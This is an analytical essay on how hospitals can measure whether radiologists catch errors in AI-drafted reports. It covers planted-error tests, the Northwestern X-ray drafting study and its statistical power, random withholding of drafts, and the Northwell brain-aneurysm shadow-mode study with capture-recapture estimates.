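Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors remained in the signed reports. At most eight clinically significant ones did, but that is reassuring only if many of the planted errors were significant. In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a language model planted supposedly significant errors in CT reports, and radiologists rated only 29 percent of the errors they found as significant. If the pilot's readers faced 30 planted errors and the same share were significant, they had about nine significant ones to catch. The eight errors in the signed reports could include nearly all of those nine or none of them.

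The screen highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, so it drew attention to an invented nodule but not to an omitted one. A larger study should count inventions and omissions separately, since readers may catch most of the inventions but few of the omissions.

Real CT systems probably produce worse drafts than the simulated ones, which averaged about one planted error each if one, two and three errors were equally common. By Corbière and colleagues' automated count, the best model on CT-RATE made 1.67 significant errors per report, compared with 2.11 for a template that calls everything normal. In 41 tests of models across four collections of CT scans, the model did worse than the template in 38. Some models also made errors that a researcher would be unlikely to plant. One reported a hysterectomy in 86 percent of the patients whose original report described a prostate.

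More recent studies have used real drafts. *Astra* (2026) describes a crossover study of 80 CT scans in which radiologists reported each scan with and without a draft, two weeks apart. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the paper on the model that scored 1.67, radiologists said they needed 13 minutes per case with drafts and 26 without. According to the paper, accuracy and safety still need a separate evaluation.

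### Comparing a draft with the signed report

An auditor can find out which draft errors survive by comparing the draft with its signed report one finding at a time. RadMatch, software by Corbière and colleagues, automates much of this with a language model. The procedure, adapted to this comparison, has four steps.

1. Split both texts into findings. A finding is the smallest statement that could affect the patient's care, and "no pneumothorax" is as much a finding as "small left pleural effusion".
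2. Match findings that concern the same organ and abnormality, even if they contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form one pair, so a reversal counts as one change rather than as a deletion plus an addition.
3. Label each finding as kept (same meaning in both texts), changed (different in presence, side, size or another detail), deleted (only in the draft) or added (only in the signed report).
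4. Have independent experts check the findings against the scan and decide which were right, a process called adjudication.

The retained-error rate is then

retained-error rate = draft errors still present at signing / all draft errors

An invented chest CT shows how this works.

| On the scan | AI draft | Signed report | Label | Draft error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion | Left pleural effusion | Left pleural effusion | Kept | Retained |
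| 12 mm nodule | 6 mm nodule | 12 mm nodule | Changed | Corrected |
| Normal heart | Enlarged heart | Not mentioned | Deleted | Corrected |
| Rib fracture | Not mentioned | Rib fracture | Added | Corrected |
| Adrenal mass | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None | Retained |
| Mild emphysema | Mild emphysema | Moderate emphysema | Changed | None |

The draft contained five errors and the radiologist left two of them uncorrected, so the retained-error rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. The emphysema error doesn't count, because the draft was right and the radiologist introduced the mistake.

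An auditor who skipped the fourth step and assumed that the signed report was correct would instead count the nodule, heart, fracture and emphysema as four corrected draft errors, for a retained-error rate of zero. Every report in the hospital would have the same rate, because an error that survives looks like agreement between the draft and the radiologist. The adrenal mass is even harder to find, since neither the draft nor the signed report mentions it. Planting errors avoids much of the auditing work because the researcher already knows what is wrong with the draft.

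An audit needs rules for partial corrections and discarded drafts. If the radiologist had changed the nodule from 6 mm to only 8 mm, it seems safer to count the error as retained, because the radiologist may have anchored on the draft's figure. A clinician who discards a draft removes all its errors without necessarily noticing any, so an auditor should report discarded drafts separately.

The retained-error rate measures how often draft errors remain in the signed report, not how often the AI draft caused them, since the radiologist might have missed the adrenal mass without any draft. The rate also has to be read alongside the number of draft errors, because a lower rate can leave more errors in signed reports. Retaining 10 percent of 1,000 draft errors leaves 100, while retaining 40 percent of 100 leaves 40.

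Software seems good enough for matching but not for judging how serious an error is. When three radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations, they confirmed 98.5 percent of its matches but only 75 of the 100 errors it had classed as significant. Radiologists also disagreed with each other in Corbière and colleagues' CT benchmark, more about which errors were significant than about how many there were.

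### Edits as evidence of care

An unedited draft suggests poor scrutiny only if the draft was wrong, so counting edits automatically with software can't replace expert review. A radiologist who studies the scan for ten minutes and finds the draft correct should sign it unchanged. Half of the scans in the pilot had no planted errors in their drafts, so a careful reader may have had little reason to alter them.

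Edits are just as ambiguous, because clinicians often make them for reasons unrelated to checking. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed notes from 30,000 patient encounters, drafted by a system that listens to the consultation. They estimate that over 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one clinical change that the system's input did not support. Such a change may well be correct, for example if the clinician adds a test result that the system never received, but the clinician can make it without reading the rest of the draft. Other edits changed only layout, abbreviations or style.

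The amount of editing is also a poor guide. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance as a common measure of how clinicians revise AI-drafted messages. Edit distance usually counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Replacing "left" with "right" takes four changes and could prevent an operation on the wrong side, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a preferred style might take 200 and make no difference to the patient.

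Teaching hospitals have long used the same arrangement with trainees, who draft reports for senior radiologists to revise. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, collected 255 such revisions from 50 abdominal CT examinations in an emergency department. Of these, 171 added information, 55 made corrections and 29 clarified the wording. A radiologist who reviewed the revisions against the images judged 184 clinically negligible and only 19 critical. If AI drafts resemble trainees' drafts, an audit limited to false statements will miss the most common problem, which is omissions. The comparison is imperfect because trainees working overnight often write deliberately brief reports covering only urgent findings.

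The reviewer fully agreed with 220 of the revisions, partly agreed with 27 and considered eight wrong or unnecessary. The senior radiologists' changes were therefore usually sound. But the figures cover only changes to the draft, so they don't count the trainees' errors that the senior radiologists left uncorrected.

Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, compared 5,000 trainee drafts with the final breast-imaging reports, and also treated the final reports as correct without re-reading the images. They found that some senior radiologists gave the size and position of every cyst, while others wrote only that both breasts contained benign cysts. A trainee could therefore receive many edits from one supervisor and few from another for the same draft. For a separate test of automated feedback, the researchers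 excluded pairs with an edit distance of 50 or less. That cutoff is reasonable in a teaching study, but in an error audit it would discard a report in which the only edit was from "left" to "right".

### Wrong drafts of replies to patients

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues directly estimates retention, though for messages rather than scans. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary-care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, or roughly 53 of 80 across all 20 physicians. All but one sent at least one erroneous reply, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

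Two-thirds is high, given that more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong and the physicians had repeated chances to become suspicious. But the rate is based on only four errors, so one unusually subtle error could have raised the average a lot. Some of the 53 may also have been shared errors rather than AI-induced ones.

The scoping review found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit those they used. This is consistent with Biro and colleagues' result, since a physician can shorten a message or soften its tone and still send the error. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes another study in which drafts introduced errors and unnecessary details. A physician who is cutting those details may have less attention for the errors.

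### Making planted errors realistic

The value of a planted error depends on how closely it resembles a real one. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReXErr*, developed a method for producing realistic errors in chest X-ray reports. With the help of radiologists, they drew up 12 types of error in three groups:

- Content errors invent a finding or a medical device, or turn a real finding into its absence.
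- Context errors change a location, severity or measurement, or the name or position of a device.
- Language errors are repetitions, contradictions, typos and homophones, such as "know" for "no".

For each report, the software normally picks one type from each group. It picks context errors only if a keyword search finds something to change, such as a measurement. It gives extra weight to the contexts that reports mention least often, so that rare types still appear. The language model GPT-4o then rewrites the report with the chosen errors. A clinician who reviewed 100 altered reports considered 83 of them plausible as the work of a person or an AI.

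Rao and colleagues designed ReXErr to help train software that corrects reports, and its output would need changes before anyone used it to test radiologists. A reader can spot a typo or a contradiction without looking at the scan, so catching one doesn't show that the reader checked the images. The errors are also too frequent, because Rao and colleagues told GPT-4o to put one in every sentence if it could. Some are obvious from the rest of the report. In one published example, the findings place the tip of a breathing tube 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides, while the impression still has the correct 4.3 cm.

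Human review can remove many of these faults. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a resident inserted errors into 100 reports by hand, and board-certified radiologists decided together which to keep, leaving 397 errors. This is slower, but a hospital testing its radiologists needs far fewer errors than a company training software.

### Planted errors as a recurring check

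*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that guidance on clinical AI calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether that oversight is working. A hospital could find out by planting errors in a few drafts each month and tracking the retained-error rate.

Airport security already does something similar, called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon or other prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners get a message when they find the item, and if they miss it, a message immediately explains that the image was artificial, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. Because real weapons are rare, the inserted images give screeners practice and feedback that ordinary work cannot. But screeners recognise some of them as artificial, according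 to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and others show a weapon where no terrorist would put it. Detection rates for images like these would overstate the screeners' vigilance.

Planted errors test whether radiologists catch that kind of error under working conditions. They don't show how often the AI makes such errors, which requires expert review of real drafts. They also don't show how many of the errors left in final reports were caused by the AI, unless other radiologists report the same scans without a draft to provide a baseline. Real AI errors also tend to fall on difficult images, so radiologists may miss more of them than of errors planted on easy ones.

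The test needs enough planted errors to give a reliable estimate. If radiologists leave 20 of 100 planted errors in the reports, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 12 to 28 percent, which is precise enough to assess a department. With ten errors per person, each person's result would be mostly chance, so managers shouldn't use it to rank individuals.

The safest way to run the check is on old scans with known answers, in a test system that has no connection to patients' records. However, radiologists would know they were being tested and would probably search harder than usual. Planting errors in live drafts gives a more realistic result, but a radiologist who missed one would sign a false report about a patient. The software would therefore have to hold the signed report, reveal the planted error whether or not the radiologist had caught it, and release the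 report only after the radiologist had checked that finding on the scan and signed again.

Automatically restoring the original sentence would not be enough, because the radiologist may have reworded the error, repeated it in the impression or recommended treatment because of it. Anchoring could also have shifted the radiologist's own measurement, which a search for the planted text would not find.

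Urgent scans should be exempt from this because holding a report delays care. Sun and colleagues note that emergency doctors may act on a preliminary report before the final one is ready, so only the radiologist should be able to see a draft with a planted error. If the checking software fails, the report should stay on hold until someone reviews it. The hospital must also keep the altered drafts out of any data that it or its supplier uses to train AI.

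Radiologists should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. If one draft in five contained a planted error, radiologists would start hunting for them, and the retained-error rate would no longer reflect how they treat ordinary drafts. At one in 100, a department that issues 10,000 reports a month would still collect 100 results each month.

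## AI drafts in routine use at Northwestern Medicine

Studies with planted errors don't show whether reports become more or less accurate once a hospital adopts AI drafting. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied real reports at Northwestern Medicine, a network of 12 hospitals in Illinois. Radiologists worked faster with AI drafts, and reviewers found no difference in accuracy between reports written with and without them. But the reviewers checked only 800 reports, too few to rule out a substantial rise in serious errors.

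### Who used the drafts

Northwestern's engineers trained the model on about 4.2 million X-ray examinations. It usually produced a draft within seconds, and approved radiologists could select the draft as a template in their dictation software. They had to attest that they had interpreted the images themselves and corrected the draft where necessary.

Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 radiologists signed 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts. The researchers compared these with 11,980 reports that the same radiologists had written just before they first used the system. The mean time per report was 15.5 percent lower with drafts, down from 189.2 seconds to 159.8.

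The time saved varied widely among the 22 radiologists, and Huang and colleagues' supplement shows that seven were slower on average with drafts. Two of the three heaviest users saved less than three seconds per report. The third cut the average from 143.5 to 84.8 seconds over 2,993 reports, which accounts for about four-fifths of all the time saved. The researchers still found an average saving per report when they left out any one radiologist. An auditor looking for drafts that radiologists accept too quickly should start with the radiologist who saved the most time, although that person may simply have spent less time dictating.

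Northwestern Engineering's *New AI Transforms Radiology with Speed, Accuracy Never Seen Before* (2025) describes the drafts as "95 percent complete". In the study, radiologists' word changes typically amounted to 31 percent of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63 percent for others. Many of these edits may have been stylistic.

### How the peer review worked

Eight radiologists reviewed 400 reports written before the AI drafts were introduced and 400 written with them. Each group contained 200 chest X-rays and 200 X-rays of other parts of the body. Two generalists and two heart and lung specialists rated the chest reports, and four musculoskeletal specialists rated the rest.

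The researchers chose reports at random, with equal numbers from each radiologist. Reviewers did not know who had written a report or whether the writer had used a draft, and nobody reviewed their own work. They interpreted the images before judging the report, which reduced the risk that its wording would anchor them. They then rated its clinical accuracy:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | All findings appropriately reported |
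| 3 | Critical findings right, one or more others wrong |
| 2 | One or more critical findings wrong, others right |
| 1 | Both kinds wrong, or most of the report wrong |

A finding was critical if a mistake about it would change the patient's immediate treatment. Reviewers had to explain any score below 4, and they rated the wording separately on a three-point scale.

The procedure was careful, but it covered only ten of the 22 radiologists, because the others had not yet written enough reports with drafts. It sampled equally from each of the ten, so the radiologist with 2,993 drafted reports contributed only about 22. The reviewers gave unanimous accuracy scores to only 61.4 percent of the reports, so at least one reviewer found some fault with at least 38.6 percent.

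The blinding may also have been imperfect, because the drafts followed one standard format that reviewers from the same institution could have recognised. The supplement shows that they rated the wording of chest reports significantly higher when the writer had used a draft, although the abstract reports no overall difference in text quality.

### What "no difference" rules out

The test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. If drafts had no effect on the ratings, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41 percent of the time. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result is not evidence that the error rates were equal.

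Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of cases a study needs in each arm to compare two proportions:

*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *p̄* is their average. For the usual 5 percent significance threshold, *z*₁ is 1.96. Setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives the study 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

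Suppose 4 percent of reports contain a critical error without drafts and 9 percent do with them. Then *p̄* is 0.065 and

*n* = (1.96 × 0.349 + 0.842 × 0.347)² / 0.05² ≈ 381

A study with 400 reports per arm can reliably detect a rise from 4 percent to about 9 percent, but it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of missing a doubling to 8 percent.

The 4 percent is only an assumption, because Huang and colleagues show the ratings in a chart and don't give an error rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023), a study at the same institution, offers a rough guide. Emergency doctors rated radiologists' chest X-ray reports, and 51 of 1,000 ratings, or 5.1 percent, indicated a critical disagreement, though the study's statistical model put the probability nearer 2 percent. For chest X-rays alone,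 there are also only 200 reports per arm.

| Error rate without drafts | Detectable rate, 400 per arm | Detectable rate, 200 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 4% | 9% | 11.5% |
| 5.1% | 10% | 13% |

If reviewers had found 16 critical errors in each arm of 400 reports, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. Equal counts would therefore not rule out an increase of up to about 270 critical errors per 10,000 reports.

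The researchers' own analysis was more sensitive than this to a general decline in quality, because it used the whole four-point scale and several reviewers per report. But they chose the sample size to detect a shift in ratings rather than a rise in critical errors. In the supplement, they report a difference in accuracy ratings of 0.30 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.20, but do not specify which arm it favours. The upper end of the 95 percent interval is 0.69, so one arm's odds of a better rating could be about twice the other's.

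Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists add to correct signed reports. They found 16 in 11,980 reports from before the drafts and 17 in 11,980 reports written with them. Freeman (2025), in *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*, repeats their interpretation that these counts suggest quality did not change. But radiologists write addenda only when someone notices a mistake. If 4 percent of the earlier reports contained an error, the 16 addenda corrected only one in 30 of about 480 errors. A radiologist who has accepted a plausible error from a draft has little reason to return to the report.

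Equal error rates would also not show that the drafts caused no errors, since the drafts could have prevented ten and added ten others. The researchers looked for a change in the mix of omissions, invented findings and errors of context, and found none. But dividing a small number of errors into three types makes a change even harder to detect.

### What a before-and-after comparison confounds

Things other than the software can change between two periods. Winter brings more chest infections, scanners change, and radiologists gain experience. The samples can also differ by chance. Among the non-chest reports in the peer review, the number on rib X-rays rose from six before the drafts to 15 with them, while the number on hand X-rays fell from 30 to 17. If radiologists err more often on ribs than on hands, this difference would make the drafts look worse than they were.

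Radiologists could ignore a draft and dictate as usual, which may have had the opposite effect. They may have used drafts mainly when the case was simple or the draft looked good. The earlier reports were consecutive, so they were not selected in this way.

The researchers compared reading times with those of radiologists who never used the drafts. These non-users averaged 184 seconds per report in the earlier period and 194 in the later one, so a general speed-up doesn't explain the time saved. But the peer review included no reports by non-users, so the researchers couldn't tell whether accuracy had changed generally. Comparing users directly with non-users would cause other problems, because the hospital introduced the drafts by location and specialty, and the radiologists who adopted them may have been unusually careful or unusually keen on AI.

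Northwestern's follow-up on CT scans had a similar design. It covered 52,230 scans, compared reports written with AI drafts to earlier reports, and found no difference in the rate of addenda (Carey, 2025, *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*).

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not randomised and suggest having two people read each X-ray. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a study that did this. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's images separately, one with an AI draft and one without, before a senior radiologist finalised the report. According to the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), the researchers assigned the groups with a computer-generated sequence and sealed envelopes. Average quality scores were 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. Having two people read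 the same images removes differences between patients and periods from the comparison, but it doubles the reading work. The two reports can also differ simply because different people wrote them.

### A pneumothorax flag that nobody saw

In a separate part of the Northwestern study, the researchers ran the AI in shadow mode, logging its warnings without showing them to clinicians. From February to April 2024, software checked the AI's drafts on 97,651 X-rays for unexpected, serious pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

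Radiologists' final reports recorded 33 such cases of pneumothorax in which they had notified the clinical team. The software had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7 percent, and its specificity was 99.9 percent. With only 33 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 56 to 85 percent. The specificity was high partly because the condition is rare, and 54 of the software's 78 flags were still for X-rays outside the 33, although many of those did show a pneumothorax.

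These figures don't measure the radiologists' error rate, because the researchers treated the final reports as correct. A pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the AI missed would not be among the 33, and one that only the radiologist missed would count as a false alarm. The flags exposed some delays in care. In one case, an emergency department discharged a patient after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and called the patient back six hours later.

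### Withholding drafts at random

A hospital could obtain a baseline from the same radiologists in the same weeks by having them dictate without seeing the AI draft in a random share of cases, perhaps 5 percent. A computer would select these cases before anyone opened the images, and the software would still draft and store a report for every case.

Researchers have already done something similar with simpler software. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, the system generated and logged alerts for clinicians in the control group without displaying them. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent alert at Vanderbilt that randomises patients from within the health record.

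Storing the hidden drafts allows auditors to separate added errors from prevented ones. Suppose that experts review 1,000 reports from each arm and find that 100 drafts in each arm contained one error (all figures invented):

| Errors in signed reports | Draft withheld | Draft shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same error as the draft, when it was wrong (100 reports) | 10 | 25 |
| Any error, when the draft was right (900 reports) | 30 | 15 |
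| Total | 40 | 40 |

The total error rate was 4 percent in both arms. When the draft was wrong, radiologists made the same error in 10 percent of cases without seeing the draft and in 25 percent after seeing it. By the same subtraction as in the wrong-advice experiments, at least about 15 of the 25 errors per 100 wrong drafts were AI-induced. Correct drafts prevented a net 15 other errors, which kept the total the same.

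This comparison also needs fewer reviews. Detecting a rise in the total error rate from 4 to 5 percent would take about 6,750 reports per arm. Detecting the difference between 10 and 25 percent would take about 100 wrong drafts per arm, which means about 1,000 reports per arm if one draft in ten is wrong, or 5,000 if one in 50 is.

A department that issues 10,000 reports a month and withholds 5 percent of drafts would collect 1,000 withheld cases in two months. At Northwestern's average saving of 29.4 seconds per report, its radiologists would spend about eight more hours in total on those cases. Expert review would take far longer. Assuming a hypothetical five minutes per report, checking 2,000 reports and their drafts would take 167 hours.

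Withholding a potentially helpful tool from some patients raises an ethical question, which Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* for software that predicts patients' risk of disease. Once doctors treat patients based on these predictions, the outcomes no longer show what the risk would have been without the predictions, and software retrained on those outcomes can underestimate the danger. The paper therefore proposes withholding the risk score from a random group and argues that refusing to do so can be the less ethical choice, because everyone else would then receive worse predictions. Under its assumptions, the total cost grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the cost.

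Withholding drafts is probably easier to justify, since patients would still get an ordinary radiologist's report and Northwestern has not shown that drafts improve accuracy. That justification would weaken if later evidence showed that drafts prevent serious errors. A hospital should release any withheld draft that mentions a life-threatening finding. Because every case has a draft, auditors can exclude such cases from both arms by the same rule, though the audit would then not cover them.

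Auditors should compare cases by whether the computer assigned them a visible draft, not by whether the radiologist used it. Otherwise, radiologists' choices about when to use a draft would bias the results again. Radiologists will also notice when a draft is missing and may read more carefully. Over time, they may lose some skill by relying on drafts and make more errors without them, which would raise the baseline error rate and make the drafts look safer than they are. To detect this, a hospital should measure its radiologists' error rate before introducing drafts.

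## Measuring human error while the AI stays hidden: brain aneurysms at Northwell Health

Shadow mode always hides the AI's output, so it can give a hospital an AI-free baseline for every case, whereas withholding drafts at random gives one for only a small share. Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, used shadow mode to test software that looks for brain aneurysms, and its researchers published the results in the Journal of the American College of Radiology in September 2026. The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had missed, but it missed 30 that they found.

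An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall. Many never cause symptoms, but one that ruptures in the brain is an emergency. Radiologists look for aneurysms with CT angiography, which uses an injected contrast agent to make blood vessels visible. In the study described in Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, an algorithm from the Israeli company Aidoc processed 3,856 of these examinations while radiologists read them as usual. When the AI's result differed from the radiologist's report, independent neuroradiologists, who specialise in imaging the brain, reviewed the scan and decided which was right.

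### Rebuilding the table

Russo reports that the AI alone found 55 confirmed aneurysms and raised 46 false alarms, and that it detected 84.6 percent of all aneurysms while the radiologists detected 71.8 percent. These figures are enough to work out how many aneurysms both found. If that number is *B*, the AI found *B* + 55 out of *B* + 85, so

(*B* + 55) / (*B* + 85) = 0.846

which gives a *B* of about 110. The radiologists' sensitivity gives the same answer. Russo also reports that 92.7 percent of the radiologists' positive findings were correct, which means 140 out of 151, so the radiologists raised 11 false alarms of their own.

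| Radiologist's report | AI output | Examinations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm | Aneurysm | 110 | Presumed real |
| No aneurysm | Aneurysm | 55 | Experts confirmed it |
| No aneurysm | Aneurysm | 46 | Experts rejected it |
| Aneurysm | No aneurysm | 30 | Experts confirmed it |
| Aneurysm | No aneurysm | 11 | Experts rejected it |
| No aneurysm | No aneurysm | 3,604 | Presumed normal |

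The reconstruction fits the published percentages. The AI's sensitivity is 165/195, or 84.6 percent, and the radiologists' is 140/195, or 71.8 percent. The two agreed on 3,714 of the 3,856 examinations, or 96.3 percent, compared with the published "more than 96%". Adding the 55 detections that only the AI made to the radiologists' 140 would raise the total by 39 percent.

The fit also suggests that the study counted examinations rather than individual aneurysms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) likewise refers to 55 "aneurysm cases". If so, the study may have counted a scan as an agreement when the radiologist reported one aneurysm and the AI marked a different one, even though each had missed an aneurysm.

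In the rebuilt table, the AI raised 46 false alarms and the radiologists raised 11. Imaging Technology News reported that the two were similarly good at avoiding false alarms, and their specificities were close, at 98.7 percent for the AI and 99.7 percent for the radiologists. The one-point difference led to many more false alarms because about 95 percent of the patients had no known aneurysm.

Other hospitals have found a similar pattern with different software. In 11,694 scans at Stony Brook University, RapidAI's software found about 150 aneurysms that radiologists had missed but failed to detect about 63 that they had found, according to AuntMinnie's *AANS*. The size of the gain varies, and an earlier retrospective study of 2,617 scans put it at 23 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI software flags missed intracranial aneurysms on CTA*.

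### The agreements that nobody checked

The experts reviewed only the 142 disagreements. They did not review the 3,604 scans that both the radiologist and the AI considered clear, so a scan with an aneurysm that both missed counted as normal. Similarly, a harmless loop in an artery that both mistook for an aneurysm would be among the 110 presumed aneurysms.

Statisticians call this method discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, devoted an appendix of *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* to the method's problems. In a draft of the guidance, the agency called the method inadequate on its own for estimating the value of a new test against an imperfect standard, according to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*. Reviewing a disagreement always credits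 one side with a correct answer, but because nobody reviews the agreements, cases where both sides were wrong go undetected.

Both sensitivities are therefore likely to be too high. If the AI and the radiologists both missed *x* aneurysms, the radiologists' sensitivity is 140/(195 + *x*), so the published 71.8 percent is correct only if *x* is zero. The 39 percent gain does not depend on *x*, because it compares 55 with 140, and neither number includes the shared misses. Without counting the shared misses, a hospital can still learn how much the AI could add, but not its radiologists' baseline error rate.

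The remedy is to review some of the agreements as well. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, a study of AI that searches brain MRI scans for aneurysms, experts reviewed every scan the AI had marked, plus 75 randomly selected scans from each of two groups. They could see the AI's marks, so its output may have influenced them too.

Reviewing 75 scans at Northwell would probably reveal little because shared misses are so rare. If 15 of the 3,604 presumed normal scans contained an aneurysm, a random sample of 75 would include none of them nearly three times out of four. Experts reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would find about four, if they noticed every aneurysm in it.

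### Estimating what both missed

Capture-recapture can produce an estimate with less work. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists apply the same logic to two incomplete lists of patients or deaths.

At Northwell, the AI's detections can serve as the first catch. It found 165 aneurysms, and radiologists independently found 110 of those, or two-thirds. If the AI's 165 are typical of all the aneurysms, then the radiologists found two-thirds of the total, and their 140 detections imply a total of

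165 × 140 / 110 = 210

The two sources together found 195 cases, so they missed about 15. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which estimated unreported deaths from official and church records, gives a shorter way to calculate this. The estimated number missed is the cases found only by one source times those found only by the other, divided by the cases found by both, or 55 × 30 / 110 = 15.

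*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, a variant that reduces bias in small samples and provides a confidence interval. For Northwell, the formula also gives a total of about 210 aneurysms, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 200 to 220. That means the radiologists and the AI both missed between 5 and 25 of the same aneurysms. If they both missed 15, the radiologists' sensitivity would fall from 71.8 to 66.7 percent and the AI's from 84.6 to 78.6 percent.

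The estimate of shared misses is small when the two lists overlap heavily. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 3,316 patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs, also reviewed only disagreements. The AI missed 23 of 717 known clots and the radiologists missed 60, so both found the same 634. The formula puts the number missed by both at only about two.

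All of this assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that an aneurysm the radiologist overlooks is no harder for the AI to find than any other, which is unlikely. In *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026), Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the Northwell study's lead author, said that the aneurysms radiologists missed and the AI found were mostly small. According to RapidAI's account of the Stony Brook study, carried in NeuroNews' *“Largest real-world study of its kind” demonstrates RapidAI’s ability*, the aneurysms that radiologists missed had a median size of 3.9 mm.

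Small aneurysms seem to be difficult for software as well. The AI at Stony Brook detected 87.8 percent of all aneurysms but 92.5 percent of those at least 3 mm in size. Blurring caused by patient movement may also lead both a person and a program to misread a vessel.

When the same cases are hard for both, the formula gives too low a number. The invented figures below show why. Each aneurysm is either conspicuous or subtle, and the misses are independent within each group.

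| Aneurysms (invented split) | Found by both | AI only | Radiologists only | Missed by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 90 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 112 |
| Subtle | 20 | 40 | 24 | 48 | 132 |
| All | 110 | 55 | 30 | 49 | 244 |

The first three columns add up to the figures from Northwell, but here the AI and the radiologists missed the same 49 aneurysms, rather than 15. The formula fails because the aneurysms the AI found are mostly conspicuous, so the radiologists' success with those is a poor guide to how they did with the rest. Their true sensitivity in this example is only 57 percent.

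*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same bias in counts of infections and recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can estimate how far any two depend on each other. A third source at Northwell could be another radiologist or another company's algorithm, though two algorithms trained on similar scans may well miss the same aneurysms. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that researchers with only two sources can't directly test whether they are independent. The figure of 15 is probably a minimum. A random review of 1,000 presumed normal scans would help, because it should find about four aneurysms if the true number is 15 and about 14 if it is 49.

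### What the hidden output adds to monitoring

Shadow mode provides the unaided reading and the AI's output, two of the three facts needed to attribute an error. Northwell's radiologists were wrong on at least 66 examinations (1.71 percent), with 55 misses and 11 false alarms. The AI can't have caused any of these errors, because no radiologist had seen its output.

The comparison also shows where the AI could cause errors once radiologists can see its results. The radiologist was right and the AI wrong on 76 examinations. The AI missed an aneurysm in 30 of these and raised a false alarm in the other 46. A radiologist who deferred to the AI would miss the aneurysms in the first group and might order needless follow-up scans in the second. Deferring to the AI could therefore cause at most 76 errors, or about 197 per 10,000 examinations, and the actual number depends on how often radiologists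 defer.

The potential gain of 39 percent is a ceiling too, since it assumes that radiologists would accept all 55 of the AI's correct detections and abandon none of their own. If *a* is the share of the 55 that they accept and *d* is the share of the 30 that they drop because the AI did not mark them, they would detect

140 + 55*a* − 30*d*

aneurysms. With invented values of 80 percent for *a* and 10 percent for *d*, the total is 140 + 44 − 3 = 181, a gain of 29 percent. The hospital would see 41 more detections and might never notice the three misses that the AI had induced. The mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment lost 45 percent of their detections when the AI missed a cancer, which would mean 13 or 14 of the 30. A radiologist who has already spotted an aneurysm seems unlikely to delete it that readily, but one who sees a clear result beforehand may never look closely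 enough to spot it.

Among inpatients, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. A hospital could reasonably switch the software on for inpatients first. If it also used the software for outpatients, it should audit a larger share of their reports for false findings.

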